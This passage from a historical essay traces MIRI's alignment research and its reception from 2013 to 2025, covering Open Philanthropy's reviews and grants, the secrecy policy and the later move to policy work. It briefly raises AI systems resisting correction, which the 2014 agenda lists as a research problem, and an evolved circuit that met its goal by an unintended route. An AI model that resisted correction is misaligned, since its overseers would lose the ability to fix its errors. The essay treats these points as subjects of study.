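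But a problem that interests several fields may still not be one that real AI systems will face, and proving theorems about it does not show that they will. Muehlhauser's October post gives a good example from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor very large numbers, which mathematicians believe to be extremely hard. Soon afterwards Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's theorem was still true, and anyone could still check it, but it did not account for this kind of attack.

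Cryptographers find such gaps because people attack their systems. No self-improving AI existed to attack in 2013, so a reader could check every line of the draft on tiling agents and still not know whether it left out something important.

Steinhardt's advice in January would have provided such a check. He told Muehlhauser that researchers who analyze programs are already fairly good at proving that a program meets formal requirements. The hard part, he said, is finding requirements that match what people want, and few people work on this because they see no good approach. He suggested starting with present-day systems and moving gradually to more complex ones, with some measure of progress and a clear "next core difficulty". He saw no need to convince anyone about superintelligence first, and he did not expect decision theory, one of the Institute's main subjects, to be relevant at all.

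Muehlhauser objected that a self-improving AGI is a different kind of problem from a self-driving car, because nobody can test it, switch it off, adjust it and test it again. Steinhardt had already granted that the harder systems might need an entirely different kind of work from the easier ones. But Muehlhauser was hopeful about one path that starts from existing software. Researchers had formally verified seL4, a small operating-system core that can run ordinary unverified programs. He imagined an AI with a verified core for making decisions and whatever worked best for vision and movement. He even thought that program synthesis, in which software writes programs to meet a specification, might be more useful than the Institute's decision theory, though he wasn't sure.

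He was just as frank about the Institute's other assumptions. In a review of its strategic research for MIRI, he wrote that easy, strong tests of them were hard to find, and that it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of work to get evidence favoring one answer by two to one, which would move someone from 50% confidence to 67%. For 2014 he planned to ask intelligent critics, including AI researchers, for their objections, write whatever would best answer them, and then see which remained.

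## Later reviews and the end of open publication, 2014 to 2026

In December 2014 the Institute combined the problems from its workshops into a single research agenda. Less than two years later, Open Philanthropy asked a dozen specialists to read some of the results. They mostly found the work competent but unimpressive, and Open Philanthropy's own advisers doubted it would do much to make AI safer. The Institute nevertheless raised far more money than before. In 2018 it decided to keep most of its research private, and by 2024 it had put policy and public communication ahead of research.

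### The agenda of December 2014

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set three requirements for a machine more intelligent than people. It must reliably pursue the goals its designers give it, those goals must be good, and it must help its programmers correct their mistakes. They called a machine that reliably pursues beneficial goals "aligned", a word that has since largely replaced "Friendly". Their agenda has six topics.

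| Topic | Question |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How should a machine learn about a world that contains the machine? |
| Decision theory | What would an ideal procedure for making decisions be? |
| Logical uncertainty | How should it reason about mathematical claims that it lacks the time to settle? |
| Vingean reflection | How can it trust a successor cleverer than itself? |
| Error tolerance | How can designers stop it from resisting correction? |
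| Value specification | How could it learn what to value? |

They grouped the first four as "highly reliable agent design" and gave them the most space because these offered the most questions researchers could start on immediately. Three of the four had been workshop subjects in 2013.

World-models were the newer subject. Solomonoff's theory of learning, which the Institute had cited in 2013 as a precedent for its own work, assumes a learner outside the world that receives one bit at a time and predicts the next. The theory doesn't cover a real machine, which is part of the world it studies. Goals are also hard to specify. Suppose someone scores a machine by how much diamond exists after it has acted, and defines diamond as an arrangement of atoms. If the machine comes to describe the world in terms of quantum physics, someone still has to specify what counts as an atom in that description.

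Soares and Fallenstein argued that testing could not replace theory of this kind. They described an experiment in which Bird and Layzell set a program to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation with only the features that seemed relevant. This case is documented, so it is better evidence than the story about the tanks. But a theory of oscillators would probably have left out the nearby computers too, so designers who relied on proofs could have made the same oversight.

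Soares and Fallenstein also returned to Yudkowsky's comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle search the tree of all possible moves. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence.

They chose problems that people could work on immediately, that few others were studying, that would help with aligned machines in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. They left out program verification, which Muehlhauser had found promising, because it already had an active research community. This was a sensible way to avoid duplicating work, but it also meant few outsiders would be qualified to judge the results.

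### How Open Philanthropy chose the papers and reviewers

Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky was now executive director, ran into this difficulty in 2016 when it considered a large grant. It asked the Institute for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. The selection favored newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. This also helped to avoid a conflict of interest, since Christiano, now one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, had worked on some of the older papers.

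| Result | Outside reviewers | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Self-trust in a theorem prover (Fallenstein and Kumar) | 1 | Technically impressive |
| Optimal predictors, a draft (Kosoy) | 2 | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence (Garrabrant and colleagues) | 2 | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Learning when feedback arrives late (Garrabrant and colleagues) | 2 | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Logical induction, not yet written up | None | Reviewed only by Christiano and Dewey |

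All but the first concern logical uncertainty. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Two of the four technical advisers also read each of the four written papers in detail. The four advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Chris Olah. Daniel Dewey, a former associate of the Institute who now worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and talked to the staff many times. The advisers and grant-makers then met for a day to compare impressions.

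The people closest to the decision had some sympathy for the Institute's cause. Christiano had written papers with its staff, and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, had argued with Karnofsky in 2010 that small chances of preventing extinction were worth paying for. Their doubts about the research therefore deserve more weight than those of someone who dismissed the danger. The outside professors had less reason to be sympathetic, but Open Philanthropy mainly asked them about technical quality.

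### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked its advisers how promising each paper was compared with other safety research. They answered in phrases, and the reviewers gave no numerical scores. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes these answers with the reviews.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had implemented the work on the Löbian obstacle in HOL, a system in which computers check proofs. The number of generations of successors a program can approve depends on how many extremely large infinite sets its axioms assume. The outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support such reasoning to any chosen depth. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people had the background to begin such a project, though any of them could probably finish the programming in under a year. But Fallenstein and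 Kumar had not yet used the system on a program that updates itself, and they seemed to lack a working proof-checker inside HOL, which such a program would need.

One adviser rated this paper "Fairly typical" and the other "Less promising than usual", though the second also considered it the most impressive work they knew of from the Institute. Both doubted that the obstacle would affect real AI systems. They thought such systems would probably reason by rules of thumb and trust themselves on the same sort of evidence that people do. One added that if machines did reason by proof, designers could give them enough axioms for a large finite number of generations.

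Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered that the Institute was studying the difficulty because it might reveal what was wrong with existing theories of reasoning, not because it planned to run such machines and refused to pick a big number. He agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, but he expected rules of thumb to fail if they approximated a method that did not work even in theory. Yudkowsky had told Steinhardt much the same in 2013. Nobody had yet shown that the lessons would carry over to practical AI.

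The paper on inductive coherence drew more criticism. It describes a program that keeps revising its probabilities for mathematical statements and meets certain standards of consistency in the long run. An outside reviewer pointed out that the program's running time grows doubly exponentially, and suspected there was no general way to tell how close an early estimate is to the final one. The reviewer called the team "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but cautioned that this judgment was based on a quick look at two or three other papers. Soares replied that the best existing theories of learning could not run on any computer, so even a doubly exponential method was progress.

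An adviser made a more serious objection, that the paper was about being right eventually, which is different from being safe. A weak reasoner can be harmless if it knows how unsure it should be, but a program can meet the paper's standard while being certain of something false today, provided it would correct itself with more computing time. The adviser preferred to study real systems, and gave the example of a popular learning algorithm that systematically overestimates how well things will go. Researchers had found a correction that improved the performance of modern systems. Steinhardt had given Muehlhauser similar advice in January 2014. Soares conceded that neither this paper nor the one on late feedback was very compelling alone, but thought their value lay in the conflict between their methods, which had led the team to logical induction.

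Soares also tried to identify where the two sides differed. Both expected that people would probably lack a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human machines reasoned. Soares thought this would make alignment much harder than the advisers did, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. The papers contain little evidence on either question, so better theorems would not have settled them.

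### Was it a fair test?

The Institute had predicted that the reviewers would not be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. Open Philanthropy recorded the prediction and went ahead because it saw no better method. If the Institute was right, the reviews are weak evidence of how much progress it had made. But the reviewer of the HOL paper recognized the work as difficult and original, even though hardly anyone else worked in that area, which suggests that outsiders could recognize technical merit.

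The review left out most of the work of 2013. None of the five results was by Yudkowsky, so the review did not answer Karnofsky's earlier question about Yudkowsky's technical ability. It also came just before the Institute published its best result of the period.

The advisers judged the total output to be about what an intelligent graduate student would produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and expected a supervised student to do substantially better. Most did not think solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing the risk, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. The most capable systems built since then have all come from deep learning, so the scenario in which the advisers expected the agenda to help least now looks like the relevant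 one.

### Half a million dollars, then much more

Based on the review, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy said it could have defended any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one that would signal real but limited approval.

They gave several reasons for paying anything. Their judgment might be wrong, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, was also the most optimistic. The Institute brought new people into the field and had described the problem of giving machines the right goals as early as 2001, when few others were considering it. Some of its staff had just begun a second agenda, based on machine learning. Part of the money was to thank the staff for the time they had spent on the review.

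The grant-makers' reservations went beyond the research. They thought the Institute's odd, undiplomatic way of communicating had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with it. The Institute had little contact with universities, and only one recently hired researcher, Jessica Taylor, had much hands-on experience with machine learning. Respectability, one of Muehlhauser's aims in 2011, was still a problem. Even so, MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date and said it would help double the research team again.

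Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years, but it increased its support after one. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains the award of $3.75 million over three years, enough for about half the Institute's budget. An outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was as excited about the Institute's work. It had also made other grants in AI safety by then, so a large one to the Institute would no longer look like an unusual endorsement.

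They were still skeptical because of most of the advisers' opinions, but they now thought the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from everyone else's. That can be a good reason for a foundation with a large budget to make a grant, but other donors could learn less from it. The enthusiastic reviewer was anonymous, and one favorable review is weak evidence when most of a dozen earlier reviewers had not been enthusiastic, even if none of the outside reviewers among them had seen this result.

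In 2019 a committee set the next grant by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* gives the amount as $2,652,500 over two years and refers readers to the earlier explanations for the arguments. A grant of $7,703,750 followed in 2020. The four grants total about $14.6 million, most of which the Institute received after a review that found its main research agenda unconvincing.

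### What Karnofsky withdrew and what he kept

On 6 September 2016, the day the Institute announced the first grant, Karnofsky published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. It summarizes a longer personal essay, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

In 2012 Karnofsky had taken the shortage of expert supporters as a sign that experts knew good arguments against the Institute and were not bothering to give them. He now thought this was mistaken. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and found that most of their colleagues had never considered the question or were afraid of looking unserious. When Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, because its message seemed to him much like the Institute's, only clearer. But Stuart Russell agreed that the problem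 was real, and Karnofsky found none of the published criticisms compelling. Reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the issue than Bostrom and some of the Institute's staff.

He also gave up most of his argument about tools. No AI researcher he came across had used it against Bostrom. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward, and which might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. His example of Google Maps had depended on clear explanations, but deep learning made it hard to see how a program reached its answers. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but now saw a greater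 risk that it would not work.

Karnofsky no longer thought feedback loops were essential, because he had come across many philanthropists and thinkers who achieved a great deal mainly by reasoning. His favorite example was Jeremy Bentham. He still considered feedback loops very powerful and thought that much of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, gave them too little weight. He acknowledged that history tends to remember the thinkers who turned out to be right, but he believed there were too many such cases for this to explain them all.

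He kept his doubts about the Institute's main research, as the grant shows, but he credited it with better management and a clearer focus, two areas he had criticized. In his account of how his views on AI changed, he doesn't revisit his estimate that even a carefully checked Friendly AI would probably end in disaster.

Karnofsky, the Institute's most careful critic, had come to agree that the problem was important, but the Institute's own papers and theorems played little part in changing his mind. He credited Bostrom's book, conversations with AI researchers and progress in machine learning. The Institute contributed indirectly, since its staff had helped develop many of the ideas in the book.

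### Private by default

MIRI began a new line of research alongside the agenda (MIRI, 2017). Some of its ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, who now led MIRI. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares described the aims in general terms. The staff wanted a new foundation for powerful AI that people could understand and direct, as an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. They wrote software to test their ideas, mostly in Haskell, a programming language. This reversed Muehlhauser's 2011 decision against experiments and could have produced results easier for outsiders to judge than theorems.

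Soares announced in the same update that most of the Institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", so outsiders could not judge it. The staff would release results only if they explicitly decided to, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety.

The best-known reason is that safety research might help people build dangerous AI. Soares illustrated this with two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic bounds a computer's rounding errors. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster, so publishing something like it would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but the people who invented machine learning relied on it. If a theory of aligned AI were like probability theory, publishing it might speed up the wrong projects, and nobody could tell beforehand which kind it would be.

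Other reasons had more to do with how the staff worked. Researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. They also didn't want to spend time explaining half-formed ideas. Soares compared their notes to those of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electricity that he could not express in mathematics. Most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn Faraday's findings into a few equations. MIRI sought what Soares called "deconfusion", the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He thought no AI venue would accept a paper whose main result was that its authors were now less confused. He also apologized for his own academic papers, which he said poorly explained what had confused him.

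The comparison with Faraday helps the Institute less than it seems to. Faraday published his experiments, so other people could repeat them, and Maxwell could build on his work because he had read it.

Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for the Institute to recruit, help other researchers, get useful criticism and show donors that its work was worth funding. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, but thought the research would go faster overall. The Institute also had more money than before, which made the policy easier to sustain.

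Few outsiders had been reading the research closely, so it probably lost few critics. But those few had been valuable, as Weaver and the LessWrong readers who corrected the December reports had shown, and private work could not get that kind of correction. Soares said in the update that he had solved the original tiling problem, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." Until it appeared, outsiders could not check his result on the Institute's best-known problem.

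The policy partly confirmed Kruel's prediction that the Institute would hold back work it thought dangerous. But the staff also kept a lot of work private because they thought explaining it would be a poor use of time.

### The failure of the private research

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Part of the problem was the pace of the research, which they thought might be too slow to help before AGI arrived. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others looked for something new.

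This was an unusually plain admission for a charity, and it shows that researchers can discover without outside reviewers that they are failing. But other researchers could learn little from it, because the Institute had not published the details of what it had tried or where it had failed. Donors also had to take the staff's word for the failure, as they had for the earlier "steady progress".

The admission concerned only the work that began in 2017. A smaller public effort continued on the 2014 agenda, and MIRI singled out two pieces of that work from 2020. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of learning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities a machine is considering. Both take up the agenda's question of how a machine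 should understand a world that contains it. The *Journal of Applied Logics* published a revised version of Kosoy's paper on optimal predictors, which had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016.

MIRI warned that its public work was not typical of its research as a whole, so an assessment of the Institute based on its publications would have been misleading. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, about four and a half times what it spent in 2015.

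### From research to persuasion

The Institute announced its next change of direction in January 2024. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote that progress in alignment was very unlikely to come fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt work on smarter-than-human AI until people understood it much better, and would use public communication to support that aim. It would continue technical research, but probably as a lower priority than policy or communication.

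Bourgon gave two reasons. The first was that the staff had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. He wrote that the field, including the Institute, had made little progress compared with what was needed. The second was that the public had responded better than the staff expected. After ChatGPT's release, politicians and leading AI scientists began to discuss extinction openly. An article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. Bourgon spoke at a US Senate forum where the majority leader began by asking participants for their probability of doom.

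This almost reversed the Institute's 2013 decision to cut back its outreach. Events outside its research program prompted the change. In one respect, the new aim is easier to check than the old one, because anyone can see whether governments have signed an agreement to halt AI development. It would be much harder to tell whether the Institute had helped bring one about, and magazine traffic is no better as evidence than the web traffic Muehlhauser had to rely on in 2013.

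A staff member named Lisa disagreed in a note to the announcement, arguing that research was still the Institute's greater advantage in the long run. She wanted more experimental work and technical arguments aimed at government scientists and AI companies, which she thought were scarcer than philosophical arguments for the public. This would have kept the Institute closer to work that specialists could check. Bourgon said that the team working on the 2014 agenda had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, but that the Institute had not tried to expand it.

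In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. When the Institute appealed for money at the end of that year, it was planning more projects unlike anything it had tried before. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, someone replying for the Institute admitted that this made the plans hard for an outsider to evaluate. The reply added that the book and its publicity had also been new to the Institute, so donors could at least take them as a sign that it could do well outside its usual field.
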